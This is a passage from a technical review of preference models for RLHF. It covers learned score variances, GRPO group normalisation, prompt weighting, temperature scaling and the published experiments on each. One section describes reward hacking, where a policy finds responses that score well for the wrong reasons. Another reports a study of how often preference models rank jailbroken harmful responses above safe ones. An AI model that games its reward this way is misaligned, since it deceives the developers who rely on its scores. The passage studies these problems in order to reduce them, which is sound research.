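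In the main version of the method, Banerjee and colleagues trained a preference model, attached nine more output layers, froze everything else and trained the ten output layers on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The variance is the spread of the ten scores, which stands in for how much the scores would vary if a developer trained the model repeatedly. This differs from evaluation noise and, as with other ensembles, could be low in a hard domain with plenty of data. In a second version, they asked language models for the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text's aesthetic value. That range is closer to evaluation noise, though it mostly reflects taste.

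For each of seven combinations of language model and preference model, they trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. Average scores were about the same. The share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell in all seven cases, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it fell from 29% to 5%.

Part of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty. The ordinary runs gave the log-ratio a weight of 1, and the variance-weighted runs gave it a weight equal to the variance. The ten output layers had a median variance above 3, and a predicted range of 30 points implies a variance of 75. Policies that stay closer to the same starting point should also vary less. A comparison with an ordinary KL penalty of the same average weight would show how much the variance itself contributes.

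### Group normalisation

Many developers already remove differences in scale without learning any variance. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. Training then turns each response's score into an advantage:

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the prompt's offset, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes its scale. With one good and one poor response in each group, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both the easy and the hard domain. GRPO works with preference models as well as with programs that check answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines normalised preference-model scores with a KL penalty that has the same β for every prompt.

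*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if k of the G responses in a group get the higher of two scores, the size of the update towards them is √(k(G − k))/G. Such training stops when this update, averaged over random groups, balances the KL penalty. If the policy can give only two responses, starts out equally likely to give either, and trains in groups of eight with β = 1, that happens when it gives the better response about 91% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on the score gap, so it is the same in both domains, whereas without the division the figures were 92% and 64%.

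The answer would also be 91% if the two responses differed in quality by a hundredth of a unit. Group normalisation treats every prompt as if its responses had the same spread of quality, which is right for a hard domain with noisy evaluations but not for a domain whose responses are close in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which both get advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The training method in that paper subtracts the group's average score but multiplies the result by the same fixed number for every prompt.

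Group normalisation also undoes most of the corrections described above. If a developer multiplies all of a prompt's scores by 4 or by 0.4, the group's standard deviation changes by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a similar problem in a setup where the model was supposed to learn how confident to be from the size of the reward. In groups with only two distinct rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removed that information entirely. A developer who wants a correction for a whole prompt to affect training must apply it after the division or leave the division out.

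### Noise that normalisation leaves in

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the scores but not the ratio of signal to noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as true quality plus an error, so the variance of a group's scores is about v + e, where v is the variance of true quality and e is the variance of the error. Normalisation makes the total variance 1 for every group. If v is 1, signal makes up 91% of that variance when e is 0.1, but only 40% when e is 1.5. If all the responses are equally good, the advantages are just as large but consist entirely of noise.

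A tiny difference can therefore produce a large update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a group of eight responses in which seven have equal scores and one scores slightly higher. The higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it were the only correct answer. When score differences are about the size of the measurement error, chance determines which response gets the large advantage.

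*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division helped when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlapped slightly. On mathematics problems, where a program marked answers right or wrong, the division made little difference.

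### The dispute over the division

The best-known criticism of dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which concerns mathematics questions that are hard to answer but easy to mark. If a model gets one of eight answers right, the standard deviation is 0.33. If it gets four right, it is 0.5. Dividing by these numbers scales up the first question 1.5 times as much as the second, so training emphasises questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias and proposes a version without the division, called Dr. GRPO.

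Dr. GRPO also stopped dividing each response's loss by the response's length. The method made wrong answers much shorter, but the experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

Later papers disagree about whether the division does harm. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, compared normalising within each prompt, across a batch and not at all, and found no significant difference in performance. Bay and Yearick show that when answers are simply right or wrong, the division changes what training maximises. Without it, training maximises the average success rate p. With it, and with large groups, training maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which rewards progress more when p is near 0 or 1. They calculate that on a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems, the division raises very easy and very hard problems'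 share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether that is a bias depends on which problems the developer wants the model to improve on.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by each prompt's standard deviation as a way to choose step sizes. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate curves less sharply as a function of the policy's parameters when the reward varies little, so training can safely take larger steps. In their experiments, the division beat both alternatives for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the methods were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions because groups without a correct answer drop out, and that the division doesn't fix this.

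None of these arguments settles what to do with a preference model. When a program grades answers correctly, a low standard deviation shows that the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With preference-model scores, it can also mean that evaluations are noisy or that the responses are equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when evaluations are noisy but does harm when the responses are equally good.

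### Weighting advantages by reliability

A developer can keep the division and then reduce the advantages that come from unreliable scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is needed, in which a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords and bold type mistakenly scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets 1.66.

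Their preference model predicts a range of ratings for each response, and they use separate data to adjust the ranges to contain the intended share of ratings. They treat a wide range as noise and multiply the response's advantage by signal/(signal + noise). Normalisation doesn't erase this weight because it differs between responses and is applied to the advantage. However, the range describes the spread of individual ratings, not the error in the score. If the preference model has seen many similar responses, it may predict the typical rating precisely even though raters disagree. In the hard domain with 40 evaluations per response, the correct weight is 0.91, but the variance of single evaluations would give 0.20.

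The right weight also depends on whether the scores have already been divided by their group's standard deviation. With v = 1 and e = 1.5, that standard deviation is 1.58, so the division multiplies the scores by 0.63. Multiplying by 0.63 again gives the required 0.40, whereas multiplying by 0.40 after the division would shrink the scores to 0.25 of their original size. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) proves that the best weight for normalised right-or-wrong rewards is the correlation between the observed rewards and the true ones. If a random 10% of the marks are wrong, this correlation is 0.80 when half the answers are correct and 0.66 when one in eight is, because a lone answer marked correct is then more likely to be a marking error.

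Simple weights that don't use an estimate of uncertainty may capture much of the benefit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that gives less weight to responses whose advantage might have the wrong sign. On a summarisation task with a small language model, this method had a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. Weighting responses only by the size of their advantage achieved 54.3%.

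### Weighting and selecting prompts

Developers can also use the variance to decide how much each prompt counts. If they apply a weight to a prompt's whole objective, including the KL penalty, the best policy for that prompt stays the same. The weight affects only how fast the policy learns on that prompt and which prompts take priority when improving on one makes another worse. If they apply the weight only to the score, they change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, which amounts to changing β for that prompt.

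A natural choice from statistics is to weight each prompt by 1/s². This is the best way to average several measurements of the same quantity, but each prompt involves a different quantity. In the two-domain example, hard prompts would get one-sixteenth the weight of easy ones. The policy's behavior on hard prompts would then depend mostly on what it learned from easy ones, even though developers most need a preference model for the hard ones.

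Some methods select prompts by preference variance, which has a similar name to learned variance but nearly the opposite meaning. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a prompt, predict the win rate for each pair and calculate how widely those predictions vary around 50%. They prove that prompts with little variation can produce only small updates in direct preference optimization. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, gave better results than training on the full dataset.

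This preference variance is high when the preference model predicts win probabilities far from 50%. For the pair of responses in the easy domain it is 0.42², or 0.18, and in the hard domain it is 0.14², or 0.02. Selecting prompts with high preference variance would therefore favour the easy domain, even though the quality gap is the same in both. Evaluation noise and a lack of real differences between the responses both lower preference variance.

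### Collecting more evaluations

All the methods so far use the preference model's existing scores. A developer could instead use the variance to decide where to collect more evaluations, which would make the scores more accurate.

Suppose there is one response from each domain and a budget of 50 independent evaluations. The error variance of each average is s²/n.

| Evaluations (easy, hard) | Error variance, easy | Error variance, hard | Total |
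|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| 10, 40 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 3, 47 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.168 |

The total is lowest when the number of evaluations is proportional to the standard deviation, which here means four times as many for the hard response. Making the number proportional to the variance, as in the last row, is hardly better than splitting the evaluations equally.

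The developer should also consider whether a more accurate score would change what the policy learns. If a response with a noisy score is far worse than the alternatives, the policy will avoid it anyway. When responses are close in quality, a better evaluator may help more than extra votes. One specialist with a standard deviation of 1 provides as much information as four evaluators with a standard deviation of 2, so the specialist is better value if they charge less than four times as much as one of those evaluators.

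When evaluators make the same mistake, they agree with each other, which lowers the variance. A rule that assigns extra evaluations by variance alone would therefore send the fewest to the responses that everyone misjudges. Developers could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for detailed checks of responses chosen at random, regardless of variance.

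## What have experiments with learned variances shown?

The usual tests of a preference model can't show whether a learned variance has corrected a hard domain's scores, because multiplying the domain's means and standard deviations by the same factor changes neither the model's choices nor its predicted win rates. Most published experiments measure accuracy on pairs, predicted win rates or the quality of a trained policy, so they show whether learning a variance makes a preference model more useful in general, but not whether it makes easy and hard domains comparable.

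### Accuracy with comparisons alone

Fang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of preference models with and without a learned variance. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on datasets with split votes, then tested them on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of responses. The table shows how often each model picked the better response. Every model in the table learned from soft labels, and the last column gives the range across three sources of anchor labels.

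| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
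| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

Without anchors, learning a variance raised accuracy in four rows and lowered it in four. The changes ranged from −3.5 to +5.7 percentage points and averaged +0.4. Sampling error alone is about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 80%, and a second training run would add more variation. Fang and colleagues note that Evan Frick's 2025 thesis also found that a mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

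The variance did help in all three MultiPref rows, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators disagree especially often. But it did not consistently improve the same three models' predictions of people's choices, changing their accuracy on a separate benchmark of human preferences by +1.2, −1.6 and +0.5 points.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues found a small gain for their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, which adds learned noise to Bradley-Terry. They trained it on four preference datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for Bradley-Terry. Averaging five Bradley-Terry models gave a slightly higher score, 84.8%, but took five times the computing power.

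Gains of this size are smaller than those from choosing a better starting model. *RewardUQ* compared four ensemble and Bayesian methods on three training datasets, with language models of up to 32 billion parameters. It counts a prediction as confident when the plausible score ranges of the two responses don't overlap, and its ranking rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best. Model size and whether the starting model had already learned to score responses both mattered more than the method. *RewardUQ* didn't test learned variances or train any policies, but its results suggest that comparisons between methods can be misleading when the methods start from different models.

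### Predicted win rates

A learned variance should make a model less confident about contested pairs, even if it picks the same winners. Fang and colleagues measured this with the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would score 0.693, and lower is better. On the human-preference benchmark, two sets of models scored as follows:

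| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.748–0.788 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.651–0.676 |

Without anchors, the mean-and-variance models predicted people's choices less well than Bradley-Terry did, and both did worse than predicting 50% every time. They picked the preferred response 58% to 60% of the time, so their problem was overconfidence. The variance output could have lowered the mean-and-variance models' confidence, but training on these comparisons didn't make it do so on new ones.

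Anchors reduced overconfidence in both rows, but only enough in the second to beat a constant prediction of 50%. Results varied by dataset. All the soft-label versions of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored between 0.679 and 0.696, so neither the variance nor the anchors made much difference there.

### Did anchors help through the variance?

Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench in most of the first table's rows, sometimes by a lot. They fix the scale of the means and standard deviations, but they also contain information about which responses are good. The small Skywork preference model that supplied one set of anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. Any model trained on these labels might improve, whether or not it learned a variance.

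The pattern of gains partly fits this explanation. Anchors helped most where the student was weakest. The 1-billion-parameter MultiPref model rose from 48.1% to 67.0% with Skywork's labels. The 8-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model already scored 88.2%, more than either DeepSeek judge, and anchors changed its accuracy by less than a point. But Skywork's labels didn't help there either, though Skywork scored well above the student. Some students also scored higher than their teacher. The HelpSteer3 model, for example, reached 83.8% with labels from the judge that scores 81.7%. Combining comparisons with anchors can therefore give better accuracy than copying the anchors, but this could also be true of a model with fixed noise.

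The missing comparison is a fixed-noise model trained on the same anchors. It could predict that a response with score r passes a threshold t with probability sigmoid(r − t), learn the two thresholds, and add the anchor loss to its usual loss. If it gained as much as the mean-and-variance model, the improvement would have come from the extra labels.

Lou and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with ratings instead of anchors. Fsfairx, an existing preference model, scored 84.4% on RewardBench. Training it on HelpSteer2's ratings raised its score to 88.3% without a learned variance and 87.6% with one. Starting from Skywork, the scores were 92.0% without a learned variance and 91.7% with one. These differences between versions are about as large as the reported error ranges, so the variance had little effect on accuracy, while training on the ratings added almost four points to Fsfairx.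 Lou and colleagues' best results, 89.9% from Fsfairx and 92.9% from Skywork, came from a version whose standard deviations shrink to nearly zero during training, so learned variance can't explain them.

Quality labels had smaller effects on a stronger model that already output a distribution. Chen and colleagues trained their categorical model at four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Adding labels of good, normal and bad changed the four models' average accuracy across four benchmarks by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points. At every size, the labels raised accuracy on questions with known answers by 1.1 to 2.1 points and lowered it on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues also report large advantages over earlier preference models, but those models started from different language models, so the advantages can't be attributed to the distribution.

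Fang and colleagues found that anchors weakened the strong correlation between the learned means and standard deviations, which is some evidence that anchors affect the variance itself. They interpret this as separating quality from uncertainty. However, the true correlation is unknown. Better responses may really be easier to judge, and if so, a model that removed the correlation would be less accurate.

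### Avoiding jailbroken responses

The clearest benefit from using a learned distribution came in an early safety test by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023). They collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often a preference model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often the preference model agreed with human raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

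All the models in the table were trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The 0.01 quantile of a response's predicted evaluations is the value that 99% of them exceed.

| Preference model | Ranks responses by | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
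| Mean and variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Models that learned a distribution preferred jailbroken responses more often than Bradley-Terry did until the researchers used the distribution's lower tail. That change improved the mean-and-variance model by 10.2 percentage points, but about half of the improvement only offset the earlier increase. The model ended up preferring jailbroken responses 4.8 points less often than Bradley-Terry, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 1.8 points lower. The categorical model did better, preferring jailbroken responses 11.7 points less often than Bradley-Terry with a 2.0-point loss of accuracy.

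The quantile worked because mixing the two criteria gave harmful answers a wider distribution than refusals. The experiment therefore supports using variance to avoid responses that score well on one criterion and badly on another, but it provides no evidence about correcting a whole domain.

The experiment also tested only the preference model, without training a policy on the 0.01 quantile to see whether the policy resisted jailbreaks. It also didn't include the obvious alternative of training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option but point out that it requires knowing which criterion each rater used.

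### Choosing and training on high scores

Optimising a policy against a preference model tests the model harder than asking it to pick from fixed pairs, because the policy finds responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this reward hacking. Typically, real quality rises at first and then falls while the score keeps rising.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's prompts, using the scores of several preference models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the policy's responses against reference answers from GPT-4o. The table gives each policy's highest win rate during training and the step at which it occurred. The win rate before training was 14.6%.

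| Preference model | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, average score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, average minus a variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Bayesian ensemble | 40.7% | 832 |
| Bradley-Terry with augmented data | 49.2% | 576 |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | 54.7% | 960 |

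The winning policy's reward was the mean of the response's distribution minus 10 times that distribution's average overlap with those of other recent responses. Without this penalty, the results were about the same as for Bradley-Terry, so learning a variance helped only when the penalty used it. When the penalty's weight was 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tried several weights for their own penalty but took the ensemble's weight from earlier work, which may have favoured their method.

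Penalising the standard deviation directly also did worse than penalising the overlap. An overlap can't exceed 1, while a standard deviation has no upper limit, so a penalty weight that suits one may not suit the other. But the result makes it unclear how much the learned standard deviations contributed, because the overlap also depends on the means.

Suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1 and all the recent responses have a mean of 0. A new response with a mean of 0 overlaps with them completely and loses 10 points. One with a mean of 2 has an overlap of 0.61 and loses only 6.1, so the gap between the two grows from 2 to 5.9. One with a mean of −2 also loses 6.1 and ends up at −8.1, ahead of the average response at −10. So even when all the variances are equal, the penalty can change the scores considerably, and can even reward a bad response for being unusual. Testing an ordinary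 Bradley-Terry model with a constant standard deviation and the same overlap penalty would show how much of the 5.6-point gain came from the learned variance.

Fang and colleagues tested both best-of-n sampling and policy training. For best-of-n, they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and 3-billion-parameter preference models trained on MultiPref to choose among up to 64 responses. They scored the chosen responses with UltraRM-13b, an older preference model. Anchored models chose better responses than the others, while Bradley-Terry and the mean-and-variance model without anchors performed about the same. Ranking responses by a lower quantile also improved the choices. As with jailbreaks, that gain must have come from differences in spread between responses to the same prompt.

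The models differed more clearly in policy training. The anchored models stayed stable, but policy quality fell quickly with the unanchored mean-and-variance model and with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. It held up better with a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, even though that model learns no variance.

At least two of the three anchored models in this test predicted human preferences less accurately than Bradley-Terry, scoring 56.3% and 58.2% on the human-preference benchmark compared with 59.3%. However, they were better at producing responses that UltraRM-13b scores highly. Anchors from another preference model or an AI judge may simply have brought the models' scores closer to UltraRM-13b's.

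In one experiment, Lou and colleagues used uncertainty to discard data. A language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts per round, their preference model ranked them, and the language model trained on the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs produced a much worse model than using a preference model designed for that setup. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better one. In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning and penalised responses whose uncertainty passed a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat its starting point 60.2% of the time, according to GPT-4. All three thresholds they tried improved on this, and the loosest worked best.

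Filtering doesn't make domains comparable, and it can remove the hard ones. If half the pairs came from the easy domain in the earlier example and half from the hard one, a developer filtering by an accurate variance would discard every hard pair. Average win rates could still rise, because the policy would train on cleaner data. Filtering with Lou and colleagues' model may also remove the wrong domain. The model predicted much larger variances for numerical calculations, which the researchers chose because language models are bad at them. People can check a calculation exactly, so the variance there reflected the model's weakness rather than how hard the answers were to evaluate.

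There is a theoretical case for penalising uncertainty, but it concerns a different kind of uncertainty from evaluation noise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can lower the believed scores but pays a cost for moving far from them. If the believed score is normal with mean m and variance s², and the cost has the same weight β as the KL penalty, the best score to train on is

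m − s²/(2β).

Another derivation in the same paper averages over the possible scores without an adversary and gives m + s²/(2β). Both derivations use the same evidence, so whether uncertainty counts against a response or in its favour depends only on the attitude to risk. Hahami and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful only if s² tracks epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that weights tuned by experiment may compensate for badly calibrated variances. The paper has no experiments, but its argument may explain why the best weight in one study is a poor guide for another.

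### Experiments with known quality

None of the language-model experiments above had a measure of the responses' true quality on a scale shared between domains. Their methods of judging success also had limits.

| Study | Who or what judged success | Noise varied by design? | True quality known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Human labels and known harmful responses | No | No |
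| Sun, Cheng and colleagues, policy training | GPT-4o-mini | No | No |
| Lou and colleagues, policy training | GPT-4 | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, best-of-n and policy training | UltraRM-13b | No | No |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, simulation | Known values | Yes, in two regions | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | Known values | Yes, gradually | Yes |

An AI judge is a particular problem for hard domains. If the judge and the preference model both overrate fluent but wrong legal advice, a policy that learns to write such advice will appear to improve. The studies also report averages over mixed prompts, so an improvement on easy prompts could hide a decline on hard ones.

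Only the two simulations varied the noise in a setting where the truth was known. The coin flip in Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation affected only alternatives above 0.8, and the distributional models correctly learned high variances for them. But the simulated evaluators also compared these noisy alternatives with the others, whereas real evaluators rarely compare responses to different prompts.

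The models could also detect the noise without learning the right means. The alternative at 1 beats each alternative between 0 and 0.8 exactly half the time. A mean-and-variance model can approximate this with a very large standard deviation, and then any mean that is small relative to that standard deviation fits the results almost equally well. The comparisons therefore provide very little information about how good the alternative at 1 is.

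Fang and colleagues' simulation comes closer to a test of domain correction. Each prompt and response is a list of ten random numbers, and fixed formulas give the response's true quality and noise. Part of the noise depends only on the prompt, and the spread of quality also differs between prompts, so a win rate near 50% can result from high noise or from responses of similar quality. Fang and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 examples and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while the models trained only on comparisons didn't.

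The simulation is easier than the real problem in several ways. The anchor thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, and the labels come from the true distribution of evaluations. Average response quality is also the same for every prompt, so the model never has to learn that responses in one domain are better than in another. Finally, the noise varies only moderately with the prompt. The noise formula implies a typical standard deviation of about 1.3 for a fairly easy prompt and 1.7 for a fairly hard one, compared with 0.5 and 2 in the two-domain example.

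Fang and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between estimated and true values, which is not very sensitive to mismatched scales. Suppose a model learned every quality gap correctly but divided each by the standard deviation of the prompt's noise, as a fixed-noise model does. If that standard deviation were 1.3 for half the prompts and 1.7 for the other half, the model's scores would still correlate at about 0.99 with true quality. Even with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the correlation would be 0.86. A more direct measure would be the ratio of the estimated quality gap to the true one, computed separately for easy and hard prompts. The two ratios would be equal if the learned variance had corrected the scale.

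## Which methods deal with hard domains without a learned variance?

Using a learned variance requires extra labels to set its scale and a training method that takes the variance into account. Simpler methods may work as well. Some address mismatched score scales, others noise in the labels, and others the errors that evaluators share.

### A temperature for each domain

The cheapest remedy leaves the preference model alone and corrects its predicted probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every score gap by a constant T:

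P(first preferred) = sigmoid((r1 − r2) / T).

Developers choose the T that makes a set of held-out labels most probable. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that changing T never changes the order of the options.

Using one temperature for all domains can leave errors in opposite directions, which cancel when the domains are pooled. *Chinese Decision* (2026) fitted a single temperature to a family of decision models, which output probabilities over a fixed set of options. This temperature reduced overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 percentage points but made the models underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 on financial ones. The pooled calibration error was therefore only 0.28%, although the error within each domain was between 1.1% and 4.0%.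 The paper recommends a separate temperature for each domain when developers know the domain in advance.

The two-domain example shows how separate temperatures affect the scores. The network described earlier ignored the domain and learned the same score gap for the easy pair and the hard pair.

| | Easy domain | Hard domain |
|---|---|---|
| True quality gap | 1 | 1 |
| Score gap before | 1.26 | 1.26 |
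| Predicted win rate before | 78% | 78% |
| Fitted temperature | 0.51 | 2.23 |
| Score gap after | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Predicted win rate after | 92% | 64% |

The correction makes the predictions exactly right but creates the mismatch in scale. A developer who wants good probabilities should therefore apply the temperatures only when predicting win rates, and train the policy on the original scores. If a Bradley-Terry model already fits each domain's win rate, both temperatures are 1 and the correction leaves the model's mismatch unchanged.

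The hard domain's temperature is 4.3 times the easy one's. Noisier labels would produce this ratio, but so would responses that are closer in quality, and learning the temperatures during training doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature for each group of annotators with different values, but the scores in its Bradley-Terry model also depend on the group, so the labels don't determine each group's scale.

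A temperature is a single number, so fitting it takes little data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) used 11,026 held-out pairs to fit one for each preference model. But if every pair resembled those in the example, 500 labels would give a standard error of about 16% in the hard domain and 7% in the easy one. The labels must come from the domain where the temperature will be used. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a temperature fitted on synthetic questions raised the loss on a public dataset of user requests from 0.123 to 0.232. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that developers must recalibrate whenever the data shifts, and policy training shifts it constantly by changing the responses.

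### Separate preference models

Training one preference model per domain stops the domains from interfering with each other, so the criteria for legal advice don't affect the scores for fiction. But two perfectly fitted models would still have score gaps of 2.46 and 0.57, and each model's scores would have their own arbitrary offset.

Even the gain in accuracy may vanish as models grow. Zeng and colleagues compared five models, each trained on one preference dataset and tested on the same dataset, with one model trained on all five. These are averages over the five test sets:

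| Preference model | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model per dataset | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| One model for all datasets | 62.6% | 70.1% |

The larger model had enough capacity to learn all five sets of preferences, and it did better than the specialist on three of them. But mixing the data generally made calibration worse, even where accuracy did not drop. Averaging the five specialists' scores for every response reached only 58.2% accuracy at the larger size. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to conflicting preferences. The specialists' scores also had very different spreads, and a plain average gives the most weight to the model with the widest spread.

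A router avoids this by choosing one model at a time. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) start with a pool of existing preference models and record which ones pick the right response on labelled pairs. Their router learns to predict which model is most reliable for a new pair, and keeps updating its estimates while the policy trains. Wu and Lu report better policies than with the best single model or an ensemble, while running only one preference model per pair. Direct preference optimization only needs the chosen model to pick the better response, so mismatched scales do no harm. But this discards the size of the quality gap between responses, and if the labelled pairs contain a systematic error, the router will favour models that share it.

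Developers can also train a specialist preference model for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model. *RM-OPD* (2026) does this with preference models that write out their reasoning, training a single student to imitate the specialist in each domain. On creative writing, which no specialist covered, the student scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained on mixed data when choosing the best of several responses, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pairs.

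### Weighting the training data

A developer who suspects some labels are worse than others can keep one preference model and give those labels less weight. Zeng and colleagues weight whole datasets. For each batch, their method calculates how each dataset would change the model, then chooses the weights that minimize the combined change. This limits how far any one dataset can shift the scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method halved the calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness data, from 2.8% to 1.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

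Zeng and colleagues then used each preference model to pick the best of four responses for a policy to train on. GPT-4 preferred the policy from the weighted model 45% of the time and the policy from the other model 32% of the time. They attribute this to better calibration, but picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores. The two models must have ordered some responses differently, even though their accuracy on existing pairs was nearly equal.

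*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives every comparison its own weight. The developer supplies a target set, which is a small set of trusted comparisons from the domain of interest. The method trains a preference model on the large, mixed dataset and calculates how a slightly higher weight on each comparison would have changed the finished model's loss on the target set. It raises the weight of each comparison where this would have reduced the loss, lowers the other weights, and repeats the process.

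In the main experiment, the large dataset was about 155,000 votes by users of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The target set was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Weighting cut the loss on held-out comparisons of the same kind from 0.663 to 0.557. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.693, so without weighting the model had learned very little about this domain from the Arena votes. Older methods, which keep only the most useful examples, worked less well. In a separate comparison, the best of them reached 0.619, while weighting reached 0.578.

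The method also handled labels from different sources. Adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels made an unweighted preference model worse. With learned weights, training on the mixture worked better than training on either source alone. Finding the weights takes a lot of compute, but Driss and colleagues trained a simple rule to predict them from the text of each comparison. They learned the rule with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and it also improved models with up to 7 billion.

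Weighting can reduce both noise and systematic error in the training labels. Driss and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, a small, correct target set is enough to find the correctly labelled examples among many that share a bias, whereas training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves some of the bias. If the target set has the same bias, the weights will favour the biased examples. So the result for science and coding may not hold in a domain where nobody can assemble trustworthy labels.

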